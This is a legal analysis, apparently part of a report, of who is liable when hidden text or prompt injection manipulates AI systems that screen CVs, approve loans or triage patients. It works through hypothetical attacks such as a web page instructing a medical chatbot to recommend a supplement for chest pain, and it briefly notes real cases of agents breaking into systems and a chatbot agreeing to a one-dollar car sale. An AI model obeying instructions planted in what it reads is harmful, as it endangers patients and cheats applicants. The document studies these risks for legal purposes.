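Fraud law deals with that applicant's defence more directly because it concerns what people say to get money. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision is a crime punishable by up to 30 years in prison. A borrower who writes a false salary in invisible type has made a false statement, just as if the type were visible.

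Benefits laws create similar offences, and states must add a penalty of at least 15% when someone obtains unemployment benefit by fraud. No federal offence deals specifically with lies to private employers. Prosecutors could use the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications, but an employer who discovers a false degree is more likely to dismiss the employee than to call the police.

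The manipulator's liability is less clear when the hidden text is true. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a borrower who had taken out loans of $219,000 told the debt collectors that he had borrowed $110,000. His first loan was for that amount, so he argued that his statement was misleading but literally true. The Supreme Court held that the bank statute punishes only false statements, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his were false. By the same reasoning, a borrower who hides a true statement in a letter does not break that statute. A borrower who hides a command such as "approve this loan" does not break it either, because a command is neither true nor false.

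Wire fraud is broader, because a deliberate half-truth can be enough. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the fraud conviction of a trader who placed large orders that he planned to cancel before anyone could accept them. The orders were real, but they gave other traders a false picture of the market. A prosecutor could argue that hidden keywords in a CV create a false picture too, because a CV normally implies that its author wrote it for a person to read. But if the applicant has the skills, the prosecutor would find it hard to show that the employer was deceived about anything that mattered to its decision.

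Employers, lenders and agencies can reduce this uncertainty by asking each applicant to certify that their documents contain no concealed text. An applicant who hides keywords and signs has then made a false statement, even if the keywords are true. But software can leave invisible text in a file without the applicant's knowledge, so it would be fairer to ask applicants to certify only that they have not knowingly concealed text.

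### Whether a person can defraud a machine

Older English cases defined deceit as making a person believe something false, so a fraudster could argue that a machine believes nothing. Parliament dealt with this in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a representation counts even if someone submits it to a system that responds "with or without human intervention". The prosecution does not have to show that anybody believed the representation, but it must prove that the defendant made it dishonestly, knew that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended to make a gain or cause a loss. Because "misleading" is enough, the Act could cover keywords that are true but hidden more easily than the American bank statute does, although a jury might not consider hiding them dishonest.

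In Germany, ordinary fraud still requires deceiving a person, but a separate offence of computer fraud covers anyone who causes a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, including through false data or other unauthorised interference. A borrower's hidden command to a model could qualify without proof that the model believed something false.

US federal fraud law has no general rule on deceiving a machine. It punishes the scheme, so a borrower can be guilty even if the attempt fails. The deception must normally be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision, and text aimed at a model that recommends loans could clearly influence a loan decision. The borrower is also usually trying to get money from a person or company behind the machine. A defendant in any of these countries is therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that only a machine was fooled.

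### What a conviction does for the affected person

A candidate who loses out to a manipulator gains little if the manipulator goes to prison. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court restored an order to confiscate about £97,000 from a man who had become a hospice's chief executive by inventing qualifications. Confiscated money normally goes to the state, so an honest candidate for that job would have received none of it. American courts must order many convicted fraudsters to repay their victims, but in a loan fraud the victim is usually the lender rather than an applicant who lost out.

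The CFAA also lets victims sue, typically if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Loss mainly means the cost of investigating an attack, repairing the system and dealing with an interruption in service. An employer might recover the cost of checking the CVs it received, but a rejected candidate probably could not recover a lost salary. A patient whose diagnosis or treatment was interfered with can sue without meeting the $5,000 minimum, but would still have to show damage or loss as the Act defines them. The UK's Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue.

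A claim for deceit usually belongs to whoever relied on the lie, which again means the employer. Under an American racketeering law, other people harmed by the lie can sometimes sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed bidders at a county auction to sue competitors who had lied to the county to win a larger share, even though the bidders had not relied on the lies. Their position was very like that of an applicant who loses a job to someone with a manipulated CV. But the law requires a pattern of offences and an injury to "business or property", so a claim might succeed against a firm that sold manipulated CVs in bulk and is unlikely to succeed against one applicant.

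The borrower targeted by the hostile web page has better legal options, because the page's author meant to harm that borrower. If the page contains false allegations, the borrower may be able to sue for defamation. If it contains only hidden instructions, a defamation claim is less certain, because it requires the author to have communicated something to another person. The borrower might instead claim that the author wrongfully interfered with the loan.

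The borrower must first identify the author. Courts in the United States and England can order a website host or lender to disclose information that identifies a wrongdoer, but that information may not reveal who created an anonymous account abroad. Job applicants who manipulate their own CVs are easier to identify because the employer needs to know their names, but their rivals cannot see those CVs.

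Even a known manipulator may be unable to pay. American states recovered very little of what they lost to pandemic unemployment fraud, and liability insurance generally does not cover deliberate fraud. A rejected candidate who sues the successful applicant for manipulating the system could spend more on lawyers than that applicant owns.

Vendors and deployers are easier to find than the manipulator and more likely to have money or insurance. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* discusses AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. In it, legal experts call the agent's developer the most obvious target for a lawsuit and say that claimants may also sue the company that deployed it. Claimants have the same incentive to sue them when a person manipulates the system. The CFAA expressly excludes civil actions for negligent software design, so the affected person has to use ordinary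 tort law, and the vendor or deployer can answer that the manipulator caused the harm.

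## Negligence claims against vendors and deployers

To win a negligence claim against a vendor or deployer, an affected person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates. No well-known judgment deals with an AI system manipulated through its inputs, so lawyers have to argue from cases about stolen data, insecure products and burglary.

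Suppose a hospital buys a triage chatbot that looks up medical information on the web. An anonymous supplement seller publishes a page with hidden instructions for AI models to recommend its product for chest pain. A patient with chest pain asks the chatbot what to do, and it recommends the supplement instead of emergency care. The patient stays at home and suffers lasting heart damage, and by then the seller cannot be found.

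### Who owes a duty of care

The hospital owes its patient a duty of care whether it gives advice through a nurse or a chatbot. The vendor probably owes one too, because courts have long held manufacturers responsible to people whom a carelessly made product could injure.

An American claimant can also cite *Dittman v. UPMC*, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided in November 2018. UPMC, a hospital group, required its employees to provide bank details, social security numbers and other personal data. Thieves took the data of all 62,000 current and former employees and used it to file false tax returns. Two lower courts dismissed the employees' negligence claim, but the Supreme Court revived it. It reasoned that people whose actions create a risk must take reasonable care to protect others from it, and that UPMC had allegedly created such a risk by storing the data online without proper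 encryption or firewalls. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

Letting a language model read the open web and then advise patients also creates a risk. A job candidate who loses out to someone with a manipulated CV has a weaker argument from *Dittman*, because nobody tampered with the rejected candidate's own CV, whereas UPMC's employees were harmed when thieves misused data that the employees had been required to provide.

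The fullest guidance on English law is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in July 2026. Six barristers drafted it for the taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The Statement is not binding, but courts have often cited the UKJT's earlier statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters. The Statement does not cover public authorities' use of AI, so it offers little help with benefits decisions.

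A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the UKJT's view of who in the supply chain owes a duty of care. A company that builds a tool for one purpose, such as reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool would make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. On this view, the vendor of the triage chatbot is more exposed to negligence claims than the company whose language model the chatbot uses.

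The UKJT also thinks a vendor may be more likely to take on a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. This could discourage vendors from patching their products against new injection attacks. A&O Shearman replies that fear of liability for failing to issue an update will probably outweigh that effect. That seems right for a vendor that already owes a duty, as most vendors of medical tools probably do.

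### What reasonable care requires

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of the harm the precaution would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter for hidden text would cost the chatbot's vendor $30,000 a year, and that without it there is a 2% chance each year of a $2 million injury, an expected loss of $40,000. If the filter stops 80% of attacks, it prevents expected losses of $32,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is careless. That is no longer true if attackers adapt and the filter stops only half, because it then prevents only $20,000. Courts rarely have figures this precise, but both sides will argue over how well the defences work against attackers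 who adapt, because that can determine whether the vendor was careless.

Common industry practice is useful evidence of whether a vendor was negligent, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although few tug owners did so at the time. A vendor could likewise be negligent for skipping a cheap test that its competitors also skip.

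In England, courts are likely to look at industry guidance and expert evidence. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists the questions the UKJT expects to matter, including which system the defendant tested, how it chose the model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Security agencies say that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. This helps the vendor explain why its filter failed, but it also lets the patient argue, on the last question, that the hospital should not have let any chatbot that reads the open web advise people with chest pain.

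American claimants will often have to prove carelessness too. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, for which norms are still developing.

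Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without knowing how a system works, for instance when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is weaker for a manipulated chatbot, because attacks can succeed even against a careful vendor, so the patient will probably need the test records.

### Whether better security would have prevented the harm

The patient must first show that the hidden text changed the advice. An expert could ask the chatbot the same question 100 times with the seller's page available and 100 times without it. If the chatbot recommended the supplement 90 times with the page and twice without it, the patient would have strong evidence. Mandagere and A&O Shearman report that the UKJT expects experiments to fill some gaps in the evidence about AI. But the expert would need the same version of the model and a copy of the page,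 and the vendor may have kept neither.

An English court may treat a claimant's evidence more generously if other evidence is missing because the defendant carelessly failed to record it. The Court of Appeal did so in 2010 for a ship's worker with hearing loss whose employer had never measured the noise on board. A court could do the same in a claim against a vendor that should have logged what its chatbot read but didn't.

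The patient must also show that reasonable precautions would probably have stopped the attack. If the missing filter would have stopped 60% of similar attacks, the patient can argue that it would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If it would have stopped only 40%, the claim may fail, even though the filter would have protected many other patients.

Causation can be harder to prove when several defendants were careless. If the model developer, vendor and hospital each left out a check, and any two of the checks would have stopped the attack but one alone would not, each defendant could say that its own check would have made no difference. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT sees no reason in principle why English courts could not apply the "material contribution" rule to AI. Under that rule, it can be enough that a defendant's carelessness contributed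 materially to the harm.

A rejected job candidate also faces the problem of proving who would have got the job. English courts sometimes compensate a lost chance when a financial loss depends on what a third party would have done. A candidate suing the vendor could argue that they had a one-in-four chance of being hired and claim a quarter of the lost earnings. But that only helps if the vendor owed them a duty of care covering financial loss.

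### Whether the manipulator's act breaks the chain

The vendor and hospital will argue that the supplement seller caused the injury. American courts often start with the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 448 of the second Restatement, a third person's deliberate wrong or crime normally replaces the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause of the harm. The exception is when the defendant realised or should have realised that its conduct would probably create an opportunity for such a wrong and that someone might take it.

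Section 449 goes further, providing that someone else's wrong does not protect the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that wrong is one of the hazards that made the defendant careless. The third Restatement keeps this idea in different words. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else to behave badly, and section 34 limits liability to harms from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

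These rules favour the patient. The reason to filter web pages is that strangers may put instructions in them, so if the vendor was careless because it had no filter, the seller's instruction is the kind of act the filter should have dealt with. Whether that instruction broke the chain of causation then depends largely on whether the vendor was careless.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Dittman*. UPMC argued that the thieves' crime was the real cause, but the court held that a data theft was within the scope of the risk UPMC had allegedly created. It relied on an earlier case about a dilapidated house that caught fire and damaged a neighbour's property. The owner could be liable even if an intruder had started the fire, because the state of the house attracted that sort of crime.

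Liability for what third parties do with a product has limits. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to hold fertiliser makers liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists had turned fertiliser into explosives. The fertiliser was a working product, whereas the supplement seller exploited a flaw in the chatbot, which needed to read web pages without following instructions in them and could not.

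A weakness in a product is not enough for a lawsuit until it causes loss. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), car owners sued, alleging that hackers could take control of their vehicles. They did not allege that anyone had hacked such a car outside a controlled test, and the court held that the danger was too speculative for a federal lawsuit. It also rejected their claim that they had overpaid, because they had not shown, for example, that resale values had fallen or that they had been forced to stop using their cars. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. In *Hackers Could Take Control Of Your Car, But You Can’t Sue Carmakers*, Goldman summarized the trial court's earlier ruling as meaning that buyers could not sue until there was "some tragedy".

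A hospital that tests its chatbot and finds it easy to manipulate may not yet have a negligence claim. If it has to switch the chatbot off and pay for a replacement, its loss is more concrete, but it would normally claim that loss from the vendor under their contract.

### The UK statement on misuse by a bad actor

English law also asks whether a later deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT concludes that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise.

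Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that this view draws on a comparison with knife manufacturers. A manufacturer knows that some people will use its knives to commit crimes, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker makes an independent decision. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misusing a knife.

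The comparison also fits manipulated inputs poorly. It works for a criminal who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent email, because the chatbot is the criminal's tool, but the supplement seller never used the hospital's chatbot. A better comparison is *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), in which a decorator went out and left a customer's front door unlocked, and a thief stole her jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against.

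The UKJT's second exception may support this argument, since the vendor could have filtered the page. But the words "when it should have" don't specify how much filtering the law requires, so the patient still has to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care.

The UKJT takes a much stricter view of harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for such harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares an autonomous system to a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm.

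The patient's case has features of both categories, because the seller planted the text and the chatbot then gave advice that no person chose to give. The patient's lawyers will call this a failure of an autonomous system, and the vendor's lawyers will call it misuse. A court would do better to ask whether the vendor should have built the system to resist this kind of input.

### Whether published research makes manipulation foreseeable

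A company that runs a language model over strangers' text can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable, given the official warnings and the hidden instructions already found in real CVs. The test is usually whether a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of attack and this kind of harm, not the exact wording of the attack.

*Dittman* supports the claimant here too. The lower appeal court noted that the employees did not allege any specific threat against UPMC, but the Supreme Court let their claim continue because a criminal might exploit the alleged weaknesses in UPMC's system. A vendor that had received a detailed report about its own product, as Doctronic did from Mindgard, would be in a worse position than UPMC.

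The argument is less certain for altered photographs. Researchers have published attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade, but there is little public evidence that patients use them. A company can still learn of a danger from a laboratory attack. *Cahen* is consistent with this because it concerned whether the car owners had suffered an injury, not whether the manufacturers could have foreseen a hack.

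A court should judge a vendor by what it could reasonably have known when it sold or maintained the product, so an attack published in June 2026 is weak evidence that a decision made in 2023 was negligent. But a vendor that still controls the software may have to respond to what it learns later.

Research can also help defendants. If published studies show that no available filter would have stopped an attack, the vendor can argue that it foresaw the danger but could not reasonably have prevented it. The claimant then has to point to another precaution, such as restricting the chatbot to a list of trusted medical sites or sending everyone with chest pain to emergency care, whatever the model recommends.

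### When a hospital is liable for a tool it bought

Some organisations owe a "non-delegable" duty, which means they can give the work to someone else but remain responsible if it goes wrong. The UKJT, which added a discussion of these duties after consultation, gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it to treat patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken responsibility for providing.

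According to A&O Shearman, this could apply even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This is much better for patients because they can sue the organisation that treated them without investigating its suppliers.

The trust's liability is less clear if the developer was also careful. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court set out the modern test for these duties in a case about a pupil injured in a school swimming lesson. One condition is that the contractor was negligent in doing the delegated work. If a trust and its developer both took every reasonable precaution and a new attack still succeeded, the trust could argue that this condition was not met.

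Employers owe their employees a similar duty to provide a safe system of work, but this does not require them to run a fair competition among job applicants. Lenders generally do not owe a duty of care to the people they refuse.

### Why lost money is harder to recover than injury

If the patient with heart damage loses $50,000 in wages and the other elements of negligence are present, the patient can normally recover the wages because the loss follows from a physical injury. A job applicant who loses the same amount in salary because a rival manipulated a CV has only a pure economic loss, which courts often refuse to compensate in negligence.

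One reason for the rule is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. A single piece of hidden text that defeats a popular CV screener could affect thousands of applicants at hundreds of employers. Another reason is that courts prefer businesses to divide financial risks by contract, although a rejected applicant has no contract with the vendor.

The rule varies between American states. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that UPMC's employees could recover purely financial losses if UPMC had breached a duty that existed independently of any contract. An applicant in Pennsylvania would therefore still have to establish such a duty. The California Supreme Court, however, held in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) that a bank did not owe a borrower a duty in negligence to handle his request to change his mortgage carefully.

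English law makes an exception when a defendant has assumed responsibility for someone's finances. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords allowed Spring to sue his former employer over a careless reference that stopped him finding work. A rejected candidate could compare a vendor's written assessment to a reference, but most candidates have never dealt with the vendor, whereas Spring had worked for the company that assessed him.

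A lender that approves bad loans because of hidden text also suffers pure economic loss. It can sue the vendor under their contract, subject to any liability cap, but it will struggle to sue the model supplier in negligence.

For credit, hiring and benefits decisions, statutes therefore usually give claimants a stronger basis for a claim than negligence does. A claimant might use data protection law, credit reporting law or, in discrimination cases, the agency theory in *Mobley v. Workday*. Medical claimants can rely on negligence for most injuries, and in some places on liability without fault.

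### Blaming the chatbot

Pure economic loss is less of an obstacle when a company gives false information to a customer who relies on it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a claim about advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly said that travellers could claim the discount after buying a ticket.

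Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the company's website, and the company was responsible for the information there. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages. Small tribunal decisions like this do not bind other courts, but a hospital that blamed its chatbot for advice about chest pain could expect a similar response.

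The UKJT takes much the same position. According to Slaughter and May, it expects a court to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking for it. It also expects the court to look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. This approach suits a case in which an outsider wrote the text that misled the chatbot.

*Moffatt* does not help someone who tricks a chatbot and then tries to benefit. In 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The visitor could hardly claim to have relied on that offer. *Moffatt* is also little help to a rejected job applicant, whose loss results from the employer's reliance on the software.

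California has barred a related defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant is not automatically liable, and can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. The vendor of the triage chatbot could therefore not argue in a California court that the model acted by itself, but it could still blame the supplement seller.

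### Dividing a $100,000 loss

If the patient wins, the court may have to divide responsibility. Suppose the patient's loss is $100,000, nobody can find the seller, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the seller, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the hospital as deployer.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient recovers $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover the whole $100,000 from either the vendor or the hospital, and the one that pays can usually seek contribution from the other. If the vendor and hospital divide the seller's share in proportion to their own fault, the vendor pays $62,500 and the hospital $37,500.

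| Rule and circumstances | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $25,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Several liability, vendor insolvent | $0 | $15,000 | $85,000 |
| Joint and several liability, vendor insolvent | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

England generally uses joint and several liability, while American states differ. Some states apply it only to a defendant with more than about half the fault. That rule would not help this patient, because only the missing seller exceeds the threshold. Some states also do not let a jury assign fault to an unidentified person. The jury would then divide all the fault between the vendor and the hospital, so the patient could recover the full amount even under several liability.

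Under a special rule in the third Restatement, a defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is responsible for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Here the hospital would be liable for up to $75,000 and the vendor for up to $85,000, although the patient could not recover more than $100,000 in total. This seems fairer than ordinary several liability, under which the vendor pays less as the jury assigns more blame to the attacker the vendor should have stopped.

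Patients who are partly at fault may also recover less, or nothing. If the chatbot had displayed a clear warning to call an ambulance for chest pain, a jury might assign the patient 10% of the fault. Most American states would then reduce the damages, but a few bar a negligence claim entirely if the claimant was at all careless. The UKJT says that in England a claimant's fault can reduce damages but "never" provides a complete defence. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI route across tidal sands despite knowing the danger. A frightened patient who trusts a hospital's chatbot deserves more sympathy than that driver.

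### How mock jurors assign blame

Jurors may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay anyone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

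Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one. Including people who passed in only one case, 74 participants had blamed it, and the researchers could use 97 sets of their answers to see where the AI's share of the blame went. In 71 of these (73%), some of that share went to the victim, the user or both rather than to the company.

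The 73% figure depends on treating the company as the natural recipient of all the blame, so it would include a participant who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found that the victim or user received more than a proportionate share in 26 of 95 sets of answers (27%). One participant originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user.

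In the last stage, the researchers explained different rules for dividing damages and showed participants how their percentages would affect the payments. Under some rules, the victim's payment rose or fell sharply at a threshold. Participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross it. They did so in 10 of 258 sets of answers (3.9%) among those who learned about such a rule, and in 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could introduce joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. They accept that this would not help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim.

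The experiment is only indirect evidence about manipulated systems. All four cases concerned unintentional harm by the people being judged, and participants were never asked to assign a share of the fault to a deliberate manipulator. Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

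The study also uses different labels from this report. Its "deployer" is the company that makes the AI system available, and its "user" is the person who gives it a task. A hospital that uses a vendor's tool to assess patients is therefore closer to the study's user, so blame that moves from the AI to the user could fall on the hospital.

Jurors can put some of the blame on a missing manipulator. If the jury in the $100,000 case assigned the supplement seller 80% of the fault instead of 60%, the patient's recovery under several liability would fall from $40,000 to $20,000.

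## Strict liability for defective AI products

The patient who took a supplement for chest pain on the advice of a manipulated triage chatbot may also be able to sue under strict product liability. The patient must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies strict liability to AI. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It also treats providers under the EU AI Act as manufacturers.

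The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the Directive nor the 1985 law it replaces. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A chatbot already on sale by 8 December 2026 stays under the old law, and lawyers disputed whether that law treated software as a product. But the chatbot counts as a new product if the vendor substantially modifies it, for instance through an update. Replacing its language model would probably be a substantial modification if it raised the risk in a way the vendor's original risk assessment had not foreseen.

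### Which countries are ready

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a new product liability act on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and the act applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). As of 4 December, Januschewsky had found no government bill before Austria's parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed an act that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

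A patient in a country that has missed the deadline for transposing the Directive generally cannot rely on it against a private vendor. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the wording of a statute written for physical goods may limit how far they can go. The patient might then have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

### What makes a product defective

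Under Article 7 of the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look to what the public at large may expect, not what a particular person hoped for. They consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", among other things. The recitals add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective.

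The vendor can be liable even if nobody breaks into the system, because the chatbot's ordinary use includes reading web pages, and some web pages contain planted instructions. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" will not protect the vendor, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The vendor's best early argument is that the patient is complaining about information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old law to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The chatbot differs because the patient can point to a fault in the software, which followed a stranger's instructions, whereas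 nothing was wrong with the newspaper's paper and ink.

### How the patient proves the claim

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the vendor must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include test records and logs of the pages the chatbot read. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so the vendor might also have to disclose an in-house lawyer's memo about a failed injection test.

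The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 helps. A court must presume that the chatbot was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the chatbot breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

The safety requirement is the most promising for triage software, because European device law already requires information security. Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires resistance to adversarial inputs, should become another such requirement once it applies. The recitals also extend the presumption to products that lack legally required logging, so a vendor gains nothing by omitting required logs that could show how its system was manipulated.

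It is less certain that this would count as an "obvious malfunction". The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A cardiologist might consider recommending a supplement for chest pain an equally obvious failure, but the vendor would answer that its software worked normally and read a bad page.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The patient does not have to explain how the model works. The patient also does not have to identify a filter that would probably have stopped the attack, which a negligence claim would require. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

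### Missing updates and the missing manipulator

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The chatbot's vendor might use this defence if the supplement seller's technique was invented two years after the chatbot's launch. Article 11 removes the defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that can still send updates has control. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a vendor that stops may have to pay for resulting injuries.

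The vendor is in a better position if it supplied an update that the hospital never installed. Even then, the patient can argue that the chatbot had the weakness from the start and that the update would only have repaired it.

Article 13 contains the rule most useful to the patient. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article covers any act or omission, including a seller just publishing a web page.

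In the earlier $100,000 example, the patient recovered only $40,000 under several liability. Under the Directive, the vendor would owe the full $100,000 unless the patient was also at fault, and it could not rely on a liability cap in its contract. Once the patient had proved a defect, the vendor also could not avoid liability by arguing that the manipulator's act broke the chain of causation. Vendors will therefore probably focus on arguing that the product was not defective.

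### Who counts as the manufacturer

The vendor is the manufacturer of the chatbot even if another company built the language model inside it. The model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the patient can then claim the full amount from either company.

| Situation | Who is liable as a manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Vendor builds on another company's commercial model | Vendor, and the model's developer if the model itself was defective |
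| Vendor builds on free, open-source software from a non-commercial project | Vendor only |
| Hospital presents a vendor's chatbot as its own product | Hospital and vendor |
| Hospital develops a tool for its own patients | Hospital |
| Hospital substantially modifies a bought tool without the vendor's consent | Hospital, unless the defect lies in a part it did not change |

The model's developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the vendor's product. It will argue that its model was safe enough for summarising trusted documents, and that the vendor chose to connect it to the open web. That argument has some force for a general-purpose model, so the vendor is the safer defendant. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative.

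The exemption covers only free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model free of charge is not automatically exempt, because it may be doing so to attract customers.

### Whether an unfixable weakness is a defect

The NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection in current language models. A vendor can therefore argue that the public is not entitled to expect complete protection, and that a product that remains vulnerable is no more defective than a car whose brakes cannot prevent every crash.

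In a 2001 English case, patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when the blood service had no way to detect the virus in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective anyway, because the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. Doctors knew of the risk, but the public did not, and whether the service could have avoided it was irrelevant. Prompt injection is similar, since security agencies discuss it openly but few patients have heard of it.

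Later judges have been more sympathetic to manufacturers. In a 2016 case about a broken hip implant, another High Court judge held that a court may consider whether the maker could practicably have avoided the risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a middle position in a 2009 case about airbags that had gone off without a collision. It held that if no design can remove a danger, a court must weigh the product's risks against its benefits and ask whether the maker should have sold it at all.

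This disagreement may not matter for the patient with chest pain. The Directive concerns the safety of the whole product, which can be safe even if people can manipulate the model inside it. No design stops every injection, but a simple rule that sends everyone with chest pain to emergency care would have prevented this injury. A chatbot without such a rule looks defective under any of these approaches.

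A tool that ranks referral letters by urgency is a harder case. Suppose the vendor strips out hidden text, tests against attackers who adapt and has nurses check the results, but one in 500 manipulated letters still gets through. One of these letters pushes another patient down the queue, and the delay injures them. The reasoning in the blood case would make the vendor liable, but the later cases might not. Liability seems fairer, because the vendor can spread the cost among its customers and the patient could do nothing to avoid the harm. But the vendor would then have to pay for harm from attacks that nobody knows how to stop, and some useful tools may not be worth selling as a result.

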